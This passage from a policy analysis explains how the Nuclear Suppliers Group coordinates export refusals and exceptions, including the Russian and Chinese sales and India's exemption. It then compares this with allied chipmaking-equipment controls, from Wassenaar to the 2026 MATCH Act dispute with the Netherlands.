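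The guidelines do not specify how much weight each factor should have, so two careful officials could reach different decisions on the same order, especially if only one of them has heard of the buyer.

### Following one refusal

Suppose a trading company orders 200 inverters from a manufacturer in state A, saying that they are for a textile mill. The inverters' specifications put them on the dual-use list, so the manufacturer needs a licence. A's licensing officer finds that the mill is far too small to use 200 inverters and that the trading company has bought parts for an enrichment programme before, so A refuses the licence.

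A then sends the other members a denial notification, a notice that it has refused the sale. In 1992 the members agreed to exchange these notices for dual-use goods. They also agreed on a no-undercut rule, under which no member should approve a sale that another has refused without first consulting that member.

The working procedure comes from a memorandum of understanding that members circulated among themselves. Stewart describes the memorandum from British files. The published guidelines do not specify what a notice must contain or how long it lasts. A notice must at least identify the goods and the buyer, because the duty to consult arises when another member considers the same sale. Notices also seem to expire or be open to withdrawal, since the trigger-list guidelines refer to "active" ones.

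Members need to share notices quickly because the trading company can approach another manufacturer the same week. Members complained about late notices in the early years, and by 1994 they were moving to a computerised system. They now share notices through a secure online system run by the United States.

The trading company next tries to buy from a manufacturer in state B. B's licensing officer finds A's notice and has to consult A before approving the sale. A may share what it knows about the company. B may have its own information, perhaps that the mill is about to expand. B can then refuse, ask for stronger assurances or approve the sale even if A objects.

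Even so, B can no longer say it knew nothing about the buyer, and A can raise the matter at the group's next meeting. A's manufacturer also has less reason to complain that a refusal merely hands the order to a foreign competitor. Chip suppliers share this worry, and a no-undercut rule for chips might ease it.

The buyer can also set up a new company, or order inverters just below the limits, where only the catch-all control applies. Or it can look for a supplier outside the group. The NSG's paper in the IAEA circular lists six non-members that have declared they follow the guidelines: Israel, India, Pakistan, Namibia, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates. This declaration does not give them any of the rights of members, so their officials may never see A's notice unless A decides to tell them.

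### Why trigger-list exports work differently

The 1992 procedure does not cover trigger-list goods such as reactors and centrifuges, probably because officials need different information to decide on them. Whether a country may buy a reactor depends mainly on whether it has full-scope safeguards, which every supplier can find out. If it has none, all the members should refuse without needing a warning from another. The buyer's government also has to give formal assurances, so a sale is hard to hide. But a decision on an order for inverters may depend on something that only one intelligence service knows about a small trading company.

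Members consult one another on some trigger-list exports. The Nuclear Suppliers Group expects them to tell the others when they intend to approve or refuse a sale under a safety exception to the full-scope rule. Dual-use refusals can also affect much larger sales, because suppliers should be especially restrained about selling enrichment or reprocessing plants to a country if more than one member has an active notice of refusal against companies or institutes there.

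Each April, members of the Zangger Committee send one another confidential returns on what they have exported, or licensed for export, to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT. These returns record approvals, whereas the NSG's notices record refusals. Both are useful, because members cannot learn from a refusal notice that another member has already approved a similar order. According to a summary by the Acronym Institute, GAO found in 2002 that not all members of the export control groups shared complete and timely information about approvals or refusals.

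### The yearly round of meetings

The NSG has no secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna keeps its records and hosts meetings, and members take turns chairing the group, usually for a year.

| Meeting | When | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Plenary | Once a year | Agrees changes to the guidelines and lists; discusses countries of concern |
| Consultative Group | At least twice a year, in April and November | Discusses how to interpret and amend the guidelines and lists |
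| Technical Experts Group | Alongside the Consultative Group | Drafts new list entries and considers which to remove |
| Information Exchange Meeting | Just before the plenary | Discusses attempts to evade controls, and new technologies |
| Licensing and Enforcement Experts Meeting | With the information exchange | Compares how national officials apply the guidelines |

Reitmann notes that some governments send their Vienna diplomats to the technical meetings instead of experts, and that others do not attend regularly. The licensing meeting is probably the most useful when two officials read the same order differently, because they can discover the disagreement there. Governments do not vote on individual sales at any of these meetings.

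### When a buyer breaks its promises

Under the trigger-list guidelines, suppliers should consult promptly through diplomatic channels if one or more of them believe that a buyer has broken its undertakings, particularly by exploding a nuclear device or violating IAEA safeguards. They first establish what happened and how serious it was. Meanwhile, no supplier should do anything that could undermine measures the others might take, and each should consider suspending trigger-list exports to the buyer. The suppliers should then agree on a response, which could include ending nuclear trade with the buyer.

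The instruction to hold back during consultations addresses what went wrong after India's 1974 test, when Canada cut off supplies and the Soviet Union replaced them. But it applies only until the consultations end, and any common response needs everyone's agreement.

The NSG must hold an extraordinary plenary within a month if the IAEA's board finds that a country has violated its safeguards agreement, or decides that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone missing. Members have no deadline for acting, however, and the guidelines leave the decision to suspend trade to national governments or the UN Security Council.

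In May 1998 India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. NSG members held a special meeting in Vienna that October, where they discussed the tests and reaffirmed their commitment to the guidelines. They had little left to withhold, because the 1992 rule already barred most nuclear sales to countries without full-scope safeguards, including India and Pakistan.

This procedure deals with buyers, and the guidelines contain no penalty for a member that breaks them and no procedure for suspending or expelling it. As GAO pointed out, voluntary groups cannot enforce their members' commitments. Other members can object, ask for documents and raise the matter again the following year.

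### Russia's fuel and reactors for India

The full-scope rule of 1992 has two exceptions, and Russia used both to supply India. One covers "agreements or contracts drawn up on or prior to April 3, 1992". Russia argued that this exception allowed it to sell power reactors to India, because the two countries had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1988.

The United States objected and asked for proof that the 1988 agreement included a commercial contract for those reactors. According to *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Russia did not provide it, and the sale went ahead. Other members considered the agreement a legal framework that did not commit anyone to supply anything.

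The wording of the guidelines gave Russia some support, since it refers to "agreements" as well as contracts and does not say how specific they must be. But the guidelines also call for suppliers to bring older agreements under the full-scope rule as early as possible. Members evidently meant the exception to protect deals already under way. On Russia's reading, a government with any old cooperation agreement could keep selling new reactors under it indefinitely. Russia also refused to produce a contract, which suggests that it did not have one.

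The other exception allows exports that are "essential for the safe operation of existing facilities", provided that the facility is under safeguards. Russia relied on it in 2001 to send fuel to two American-built reactors at Tarapur. The United States had stopped supplying them long before, and Russia could say that it was helping to keep them running, as other countries, including France and China, had done.

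Most of that earlier supply, though, predated the full-scope rule. Running out of fuel is also not obviously a safety problem, since an operator can shut a reactor down. Other members thought Russia had given too little evidence of any danger, and nearly all of them believed the shipments broke the guidelines. GAO called the shipments "a clear violation" that threatened the group's viability.

Russia suspended the fuel supply in 2004, which suggests that the objections had some effect. It invoked the safety exception again in 2006 and met little opposition. By then the United States wanted to sell nuclear goods to India too.

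### The exemption for India

In July 2005 the United States and India announced they would negotiate a civil nuclear cooperation agreement. The agreement could not take effect unless the NSG exempted India from the full-scope rule. American officials at first considered asking for an exemption based on criteria that India would have to meet. The United States, France and Russia, all of which hoped to sell India reactors, then insisted on an exemption for India alone, without criteria.

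The members agreed to it by consensus in September 2008, after American diplomats had put pressure on several governments with reservations. They may now sell India trigger-list and dual-use goods for use in civil facilities under IAEA safeguards. India had committed itself to:

- separating its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones, and accepting safeguards on the civil ones
- signing an Additional Protocol
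- following the NSG guidelines and strengthening its own export controls
- continuing its moratorium on nuclear tests
- supporting limits on the spread of enrichment and reprocessing

Members report their approved transfers to India, and the group discusses the arrangement at every regular meeting of the Consultative Group and the plenary.

Supporters could argue that India was never going to give up its weapons or join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so the choice was between inspecting its civil plants and continuing a ban that had failed to stop its weapons programme. Supporters also had commercial and strategic motives. India wrongly forecast that its nuclear power would grow tenfold by 2020, and some American strategists openly described the deal as a way to offset China's growing power.

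Critics objected that India would get most of the benefits of the NPT without its main obligation. Several members worried that the exemption blurred the line between countries with and without nuclear weapons, according to The Loop's *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access*. India's civil and military facilities are also not fully separated, since nuclear material still passes between them. Even with complete separation, India could import fuel for its power stations and save its own uranium for weapons.

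The exemption was within the rules because all the members had agreed to change them. In 2011 they limited its reach by reserving enrichment and reprocessing technology for NPT parties, as Dawn reported. But the lack of criteria did lasting damage. Without a published standard, the members could not tell Pakistan what it had to do to qualify. They had made an exception for a country that the largest suppliers wanted as a customer, so China could reasonably ask why its own partner, Pakistan, should be treated differently.

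### China's reactors for Pakistan

When China joined the NSG in 2004, it had already sold Pakistan two power reactors at Chashma. It told the other members that it would keep supplying fuel for those two, but did not mention plans for more. Pakistani officials said in 2006 that more were coming, and that China would announce them only once the American agreement with India was in force. In 2010 China confirmed that it would supply two further reactors at Chashma.

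China relied on the exception for older agreements that Russia had used. For a country that joins later, the exception covers agreements made before it accepted the guidelines, so China's cut-off was 2004 instead of 1992. China said an earlier nuclear pact with Pakistan covered the new reactors. The United States disputed this, and China, like Russia, produced no contract to support its claim.

China also appealed to fairness. During the debate over India, it had urged the group to act on the basis of "non-discrimination", which many members took to mean equal treatment for Pakistan. This is a reasonable argument for changing the rule, but it does not show that an old agreement already allowed the sale. *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in the year China confirmed the sale, said that China applied "stringent export control measures" to nuclear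 goods.

The claim has become harder to believe with each new reactor. China began building a newer model, the Hualong One, in Pakistan in 2015. The two countries have since signed an agreement for another at Chashma, according to Vajiram & Ravi's *About China-Pak Nuclear Deal*. Its 1,200-megawatt capacity will be nearly four times that of each older reactor there. An agreement made before 2004 can hardly have included a contract for the Hualong One. By 2017 the members had nevertheless stopped actively pursuing the issue at their meetings.

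### India's blocked application

The exemption lets India buy from NSG members but gives it no say in the group's decisions. President Barack Obama announced American support for Indian membership in November 2010, and the group began to consider it the following year. India applied in 2016, and Pakistan soon afterwards.

The membership rules list factors that members "should" consider, including whether an applicant belongs to the NPT, a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone or "an equivalent international nuclear non-proliferation agreement". India belongs to none of these, but the rules do not explicitly make this an automatic bar to membership.

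India's supporters argue that the group needs every country with advanced nuclear technology, since an outsider could one day undercut it. Opponents reply that India already follows the guidelines, so the group would gain little by admitting it. They add that another veto would make decisions harder, and that a group tied to the NPT should not admit a nuclear-armed state that has refused to join the treaty. As a member, India could also block Pakistan's admission. In 2016 Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who later became head of the IAEA, obtained India's agreement in principle not to do so.

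China's conditions for admitting India have changed. In 2015, China linked India's membership to its own admission to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar group for missile exports. It later said that India must first join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which India will not do. EurAsian Times (2026) reports that China has in effect agreed to admit India only if Pakistan is admitted at the same time. The last two conditions conflict because a strict NPT requirement would also exclude Pakistan.

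China may not be the only obstacle to India's membership. CAPSS (2026), an Indian research institute, also names Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands and Switzerland as opponents because India is outside the NPT. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*, by contrast, says that American lobbying may have worn down nearly all the opponents other than China by the end of 2016. Meetings are confidential, so it is hard to tell which is right. Some governments may be content to let China object, as West Germany once let France object.

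Indian newspapers reported growing support for India's membership in 2022, even from Beijing, but The Loop describes China as still opposed. EurAsian Times suggests that India's new nuclear law, which is friendlier to foreign investors, could strengthen India's application. But the law does not address China's objections, and the IAEA circular still listed India as a non-member in May 2026.

### Russia since 2022

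Russia and Ukraine were both still listed as NSG members in May 2026, despite Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia has blocked updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's list since the invasion, but the NSG has continued to amend its own lists. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) told that year's NPT review conference that it had adopted changes to both lists after its 2023, 2024 and 2025 plenaries.

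Reitmann (2023), in *Reforming the 'London Club'*, wrote that tensions between members had made it difficult to amend the guidelines and lists. In 2025 Reitmann reported that members were also sharing less information, and thought they were unlikely to give sensitive material to governments they regarded as rivals.

Information exchange is more vulnerable to distrust between members than list-making is. Adding a valve to the control list reveals very little, and the group publishes the list anyway. A denial notification shows that a government is watching a particular buyer, and may hint at how it found out. An American official might hesitate to enter one into a system that Russian officials can read. But if a government withholds its notification, a licensing officer in another member country, even a close ally, won't have a notice to prompt a consultation.

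### Evidence that the group has slowed the spread of weapons

In its paper in the IAEA circular, the NSG says that it has "demonstrated its ability to remain responsive to major non-proliferation crises", citing the guidelines of 1978, the dual-use rules of 1992 and the catch-all control of 2004. These examples show that the group changed its rules after something had gone wrong, but not how many purchases the new rules stopped.

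Hiroshima Report's *Implementing Appropriate Export Controls on Nuclear-Related Items and Technologies* (2024), an outside survey of national systems, found that many member countries, including Australia, France, Germany and Japan, had effective list and catch-all controls in law. Export controls of all kinds covered 2 percent of EU exports in 2022, and governments refused 0.04 percent, according to European Commission figures cited by Reitmann. These figures weaken the complaint that controls choke off ordinary trade, but so few refusals could also mean that governments let through most of what they should have stopped.

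The case histories are more informative, but mixed. Stewart uses Britain's slow effort to keep inverters from Pakistan to illustrate the problems that arise when suppliers have no meetings and no system for sharing licence refusals. The case doesn't establish that such a system would have stopped Pakistan.

The group has had both since 1992, but determined buyers have still found ways around them. A. Q. Khan's network reportedly used more than 30 shipping points to divert goods to weapons programmes in Libya and North Korea, as Reitmann notes. Many such shipping points are in small countries that export no nuclear goods and have little interest in joining the NSG.

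Sellers have evaded the rules too. Officials in Soviet Ukraine once shipped heavy water abroad in quantities just under 1,000 kilograms, the threshold for the nuclear suppliers' controls. Moscow cracked down on them while the NSG was not meeting, and the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on related cases. Two governments that trust each other on an issue can therefore do some of this enforcement without a supplier group.

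India is the best evidence that the rules made nuclear trade harder for countries outside the treaty. It spent three years seeking the exemption and opened civil plants to inspectors as part of the deal, which would make little sense if it could easily have bought what it wanted without the exemption. But the rule mainly restricted India's power stations. It did not make India give up its bombs, and India tested weapons again in 1998, six years after the members adopted the rule.

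GAO concluded in 2002 that the export control groups often lacked the basic information needed to judge whether their actions were working. GAO's *U.S. Efforts to Combat Nuclear Networks Need Better Data on Proliferation Risks* (2007) still called for better data on American efforts against smuggling networks. One American official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *GAO Says Multilateral Export Control Regimes Too Weak* described the groups only as "better than nothing".

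The NSG's effect is hard to measure partly because nobody can observe how far nuclear technology would have spread without it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspections, alliances and sanctions all discourage weapons programmes too. The controls may also work best in cases that leave no record. There is no denial notification when a manufacturer turns away a suspicious customer without applying for a licence, or when a buyer who expects a refusal never asks.

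Even a full count of refusals would be hard to interpret. A drop by half could mean that buyers had given up or moved to suppliers outside the group, that licensing officers had become careless, or that governments had stopped reporting.

A more useful figure would be how often members refused a sale after consulting a member that had already refused it, since that would test the no-undercut rule directly. Outsiders cannot calculate it, because the notices are confidential. The IAEA has long wanted access to the notices to help it detect secret nuclear work, but the members have not agreed, partly because some fear disclosing the commercial information in them.

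## How chip export controls are coordinated now

The countries that sell chips and chipmaking equipment align their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers dual-use goods in general, through negotiations among the few countries that make a particular machine, and through American rules that apply to other countries' exports. They have no counterpart to the NSG, with no common list of their own, no annual plenary and no shared system for reporting refusals. By late 2026 a bill to extend the American rules had caused an open dispute with the Netherlands.

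### The Wassenaar Arrangement and its consensus rule

Western states and several of their former adversaries, including Russia, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996, two years after the closure of CoCom, whose members could veto one another's exports to the Communist bloc. Wassenaar members keep a common list that includes chipmaking equipment, but each government applies the list through its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. A member that approves a sale another has recently refused only has to report it afterwards, whereas NSG members should consult first. Wassenaar's founding document also says that the arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states, which makes it an awkward basis for controls aimed at China.

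Members change the list by consensus, so Russia can block a new entry even if every country that makes the item wants to control it. Russia's vetoes since 2022 have been the most obvious obstacle, but the arrangement would be slow to control chip tools even without them, because all 42 members have to accept each threshold and most of them make no advanced chipmaking equipment.

When Wassenaar could not adopt draft entries, like-minded members added them to their own national lists. In 2023 and 2024 Spain, France, Britain and Canada, among others, introduced controls on quantum computers with the same threshold of 34 qubits, the basic units of quantum computation. The United States followed in September 2024 with a rule covering quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and the technology for the newest transistors. The rule waived the licence requirement for many exports to countries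 with equivalent controls, which gave other governments a modest reason to adopt them. The EU amendment of September 2025 then added many of these items to the common European list.

This avoids the Russian veto, but no institution maintains the shared text, and each government can change its own version or adopt it late. Wassenaar members also report refusals only for goods on the Wassenaar list, so if Japan refuses to export a machine that it controls nationally, it has no duty under the arrangement to tell South Korea.

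### The American rules of 2022 and the understanding of 2023

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department published controls that went well beyond anything Wassenaar members had agreed. They restricted sales of AI chips and supercomputer parts to China, sales of equipment to Chinese factories that made advanced logic or memory chips, and the help that American citizens and companies could give those factories. Earlier American controls had mostly dealt with particular companies or military users, while these applied to advanced chipmaking throughout China.

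The United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China before its allies had agreed to do the same. Waiting would have given Chinese factories time to stockpile machines, but acting first created a risk that foreign competitors would take the sales American toolmakers gave up. American officials therefore spent the next few months persuading Japan and the Netherlands to adopt similar controls.

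The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in Washington on 27 January 2023 but never published it. Outsiders know its terms only from what officials told journalists and analysts, and from what each country did next. Japan's new controls took effect on 23 July and the Dutch ones on 1 September. Neither set names China, so ministers can say the rules target no particular country. But this also means that each country's partners cannot tell from its published rules whether it is refusing the same customers they are.

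Licensing has changed along with the lists. On 1 January 2024 ASML announced that the Dutch government had partly withdrawn a licence to ship two models of immersion machine to China, a step that required no new regulation.

South Korea, Taiwan and Germany were not parties to the understanding, even though each makes something the controlled factories need. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached it without setting up a process for revising it. When the United States added more equipment to its own list in October 2023 and December 2024, it had to persuade the Dutch and the Japanese again.

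### What allied laws allow

A government willing to copy an American rule may lack the legal power to do so. CSIS reviewed American allies' export-control laws in 2025 and found that their governments generally had narrower powers than the United States and less capacity to enforce their controls.

The US Commerce Department can put a foreign company on its Entity List and then require a licence for almost anything sold to it, whereas EU law works mainly through lists of goods. A member state can add goods to a national list for reasons of public security, as the Netherlands did with immersion lithography machines. But the EU's catch-all power over unlisted goods deals mainly with weapons of mass destruction, military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and surveillance tools. A Dutch official who wanted to stop an unlisted pump from going to SMIC would therefore have to show more than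 that SMIC made advanced chips.

Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025. Japan's catch-all controls, like Europe's, focus on weapons. Negotiators who want a common policy therefore have to ask both whether each ally agrees to it and whether that ally can apply it under existing law.

### How a Dutch machine comes under American law

The third method of alignment avoids that problem by applying American law to the foreign sale. For example, ASML assembles the NXT:1980i, an older immersion machine, in the Netherlands, but the light source comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego.

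American export controls normally apply to a foreign product going to China if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value. If a Dutch chipmaking machine sells for €50 million and contains €5 million worth of those parts, the American share is 10 percent, so only the Dutch government controls the sale.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department cut the threshold for American content to zero for lithography machines such as ASML's NXT:1980i when they were going to factories that make advanced chips. ASML then needed an American licence to ship those factories a machine containing any controlled American part. The rule exempted machines exported from a country that controlled them itself, so when the Netherlands put the NXT:1980i on its own control list in September 2024, ASML began applying to the Dutch government instead. The United States had in effect exercised authority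 over a Dutch export until the Netherlands adopted the control Washington wanted.

The foreign direct product rule covers a foreign product if the manufacturer used certain American technology or software to make it, or if the factory or one of its main machines came from that technology. In 2020 the United States used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, even though TSMC made its chips in Taiwan and shipped them from there. A version issued in December 2024 extends to chipmaking machines that merely contain a chip made with American technology. Since almost every chip factory uses some American equipment, nearly any modern machine with electronics could qualify.

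The 2024 version exempts exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, but not South Korea or Taiwan. If ASML shipped an NXT:1980i from a South Korean warehouse to one of the Chinese factories the rule singles out, it could need an American licence that it would not need for a shipment from the Netherlands. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the United States could fine a foreign company that broke the rule, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology.

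### Pax Silica's commitments on exports

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed its first declaration. The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign, and Taiwan took part as a guest. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India signed early in 2026.

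The Pax Silica declaration is not legally binding. Its signatories say they will reduce risky dependencies, invest together and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. It has no control list or licensing policy, and members don't have to consult one another before approving a sale. Officials could use Pax Silica to discuss exports, but of the six governments in Just Security's proposed chip group, only the United States, Japan and South Korea signed at the start.

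### What the MATCH Act would require

The bill to align allied controls, introduced in April 2026, is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) says that a diplomatic agreement, helped by positive incentives, is the "best and most sustainable path". It then sets a deadline for reaching one:

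1. Within 60 days of the act becoming law, the Commerce and State Departments identify the equipment and factories it covers. They begin asking allies for matching controls at once.
2. Within 90 days they brief Congress on the talks and on incentives that might help.
3. Within 150 days they certify, for each supplier country, either that it has adopted the controls or that diplomacy has failed.
4. If diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department must apply American controls to that country's exports and servicing.

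The departments could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for a country that was taking concrete steps. If a country adopted matching controls later, the Commerce Department could lift the American ones. It would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the country had weakened its own. This would turn what happened with the NXT:1980i into a general procedure.

The bill would cover every immersion lithography machine, cryogenic etching tools, cobalt deposition equipment and the tools that make vertical connections through silicon. Some older immersion machines, such as ASML's NXT:1950i, would be controlled for the first time. Officials would also add any other tool that China could not yet make well enough and in sufficient numbers. To meet that standard, Chinese makers would have to be able to supply 75 percent of demand from the countries of concern, and advanced chipmakers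 elsewhere would have to be at least as willing to use the Chinese tool as the market leader's.

The rules for particular factories go further and would stop sales of any item subject to American law to Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips, and to all plants belonging to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and every Chinese toolmaker. Hua Hong, for example, could not buy even a simple tool for making older kinds of chips. The bill treats foreign goods as subject to American law if they have any American content or contain chips that were presumably made with American technology.

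Servicing would also need a licence, which officials would normally refuse. The definition includes repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote advice on fixing faults. Existing foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt from the countrywide controls. This would protect the Samsung and SK Hynix memory plants and remove much of South Korea's reason to object.

The terms of the House and Senate versions have differed in ways that matter to allies, although ChinaTalk considers the two identical in substance. A substitute House text from April 2026 called for allies to require licences for servicing, but not to refuse them (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In June, Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, offered a version with more time and an expiry date as an amendment to the House defence bill.

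| | Senate bill, April 2026 | Baumgartner's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to adopt controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Servicing at covered factories | Licence required, with a policy of refusal | Licence required; less clear when officials should grant it |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

Either deadline would be tight for a government that had to change its laws. The bill accepts policies with "the same practical effect" as the American ones, so the Netherlands could comply by refusing more licences for machines already on its list. But stopping all sales to a named company could require new Dutch or European legislation.

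### The sponsors' case

The bill's sponsors argue that China exploits the differences between allied controls. FDD Action (2026), a group lobbying for the bill, says Chinese chipmakers have imported hundreds of older immersion machines from allied suppliers and used them with multi-patterning to make advanced chips. Those sales were lawful, so better enforcement would not have stopped them.

They also argue that the present arrangement is unfair to American companies. According to ChinaTalk, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not service tools in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can, even if they could no longer sell the same tools there. Servicing can provide up to a quarter of a toolmaker's income. Dutch law already requires licences for some of this work, so the difference is probably due partly to how readily officials grant them.

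*Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Representative Goodlander's office, describes the deadline as leverage for diplomacy, with a waiver if the talks need longer. Senator Ricketts's office (2026) says that uniform rules serve the security of both the United States and its allies. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, predicted that without these chipmaking tools China would be unable to make its own chips for years.

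That prediction depends heavily on servicing, because Chinese factories already own so many machines. FDD Action thinks ending service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk cites experts who expect all such tools to stop working within a year, but it doubts that forecast. Most of the engineers who maintain these machines in China are Chinese, and many work for subcontractors. If ASML and Tokyo Electron left, the factories could hire the same engineers at higher wages.

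Spare parts would be harder to replace than people. An immersion machine uses up its lasers, which come from Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. It is unclear from the bill whether those companies could still supply a laser that ASML was forbidden to install. China's Beijing RSLaser might offer a substitute, and unauthorised dealers already sell parts for many tools. For etching and deposition, a factory could switch to Chinese equipment with some loss of speed. It has no such alternative for lithography, so the bill would do most of its damage there if the supply of parts stopped.

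ChinaTalk's view that the bill would slow Chinese chipmaking without stopping it seems more plausible than either the one-year forecast or Mast's. But even slowing it depends on restricting ASML's machines and parts, and so largely on the Netherlands, the country most opposed to the bill.

### The Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government accepts export controls in principle and has tightened its own several times since 2023, but it wants to decide on them itself. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it," according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). He argued that a government must make its own decisions about national security, and that the U.S. bill would hurt Dutch security and the Dutch economy.

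*Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sjoerdsma also said the bill went "way too far" and would damage chip companies in other European countries. If the bill became law, his government would ask the American administration not to enforce it. Ten Dutch members of parliament proposed that the European Commission publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" shortly before a technology summit on 2 December, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026).

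Sjoerdsma took the matter to a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, where Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported him. Germany has ASML suppliers to protect, including Zeiss, which warned that the American measures would burden European companies disproportionately and could disrupt supply chains. Several ministers raised the bill with Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, who joined by video.

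Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, summed up the European position as "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". Xinhua reports that he offered closer coordination on equal terms and said European controls were effective, with no leakage. He may well be right if leakage means smuggling, but that does not really answer the bill's supporters, who are complaining mainly about sales and repairs that European law allows.

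### Japan and China

Japan has almost as much at stake as the Netherlands. The act could affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron, and Tokyo Electron services many of the etching and deposition tools in question. But the public campaign against the bill has been Dutch and European, and the governments that backed Sjoerdsma on 30 November were all EU members. If the Dutch win a longer deadline or softer terms on servicing, Japanese companies will benefit too, without Japan confronting Washington itself, much as West Germany once benefited from French opposition.

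China has objected both to the controls and to American claims over other countries' trade. In July its embassy in Washington condemned the "arbitrary disruption" of global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). An ally that extended its controls under American pressure would have to consider whether China would use its April regulations to punish that ally, the United States or both.

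Chinese officials and state media have also drawn attention to the quarrel between the allies. On 25 November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own export-control decisions. People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, presented this as part of a backlash against Washington. This framing suits China's interests, but the Dutch statements the site quotes are consistent with those reported elsewhere.

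### The MATCH Act's progress in Congress

In July the bill's supporters got it into a package of amendments to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict American sales of advanced chips to China. That month the House passed its version of the defence bill by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), while Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war with Iran.

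Three conservative groups wrote to House leaders in August asking them to keep all three chip bills in the final text (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). The Dutch government, by contrast, lobbied to have the MATCH Act removed from the defence bill. Sjoerdsma told parliament that this was the government's main priority because attaching the act to the defence bill made it much more likely to pass soon.

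Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval the chip measures needed, first endorsed them on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

*U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 8 December 2026) reports that Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considered the MATCH Act too broad and thought it might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week to argue against the act.

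A postponement might not help the Dutch for long. Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) cites a survey in which 57 percent of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36 percent opposed them. Gallego also expected there to be enough political support to keep restricting exports of advanced chip technology to China.

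### American chip sales to China

The United States has been asking allies to tighten their controls while loosening some of its own, including those on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. ChinaTalk reported that the Trump administration had not substantively tightened controls on chips or chipmaking equipment since taking office.

The United States has since acted against Chinese companies' indirect access to advanced chips. In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security said exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Two senators then asked the bureau to stop foundries such as TSMC from making advanced AI chips for those subsidiaries, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). The Commerce Department's rule on remote access followed on 16 November. China's foreign ministry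 called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction".

The remote-access rule makes American policy somewhat more consistent, because a Chinese company that is refused a chip can no longer rent one abroad as easily. It also reduces Nvidia's sales, so it hurts an American company as well as foreign ones. But a Chinese company that can't rent the newest chips in Malaysia may still be able to buy H200s for a data centre in China.

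The AI Overwatch Act would narrow the gap further. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to American Compass, one of the three groups that wrote to House leaders. It would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern. Senator Banks's office (2026) circulated a report that negotiators had cut the ban from two years to 18 months. The bill's known terms would still allow case-by-case sales of the H200.

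Selling chips while withholding the machines to make them can be a coherent policy, because a Chinese company that buys an H200 still depends on Nvidia for the next one, whereas a factory with an immersion lithography machine can make chips for decades. The weakness of this argument is that the company can use the H200 for AI as soon as it arrives.

The costs are also uneven. If Congress passed both acts, Nvidia could still sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, while ASML could be barred from repairing an immersion machine it had legally sold years before. Dutch ministers could accept the security case for controls and still conclude that their country is being asked to give up more than the United States.

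### Pressure now and assurances in 1975

The MATCH Act reverses almost everything that Kissinger promised France to get it to the first suppliers' meeting.

| American assurance to France, 1975 | MATCH Act, Senate version |
|---|---|
| Decisions by consensus, without pressure on individual governments | A deadline, after which American controls apply without the ally's consent |
| Decisions not retroactive, as a general rule | Limits on servicing machines already sold |
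| Informal, confidential meetings | A public law, with reports to Congress on each ally's response |
| No use of American companies' contracts to block an approved French reactor sale | American jurisdiction over goods with any American content |

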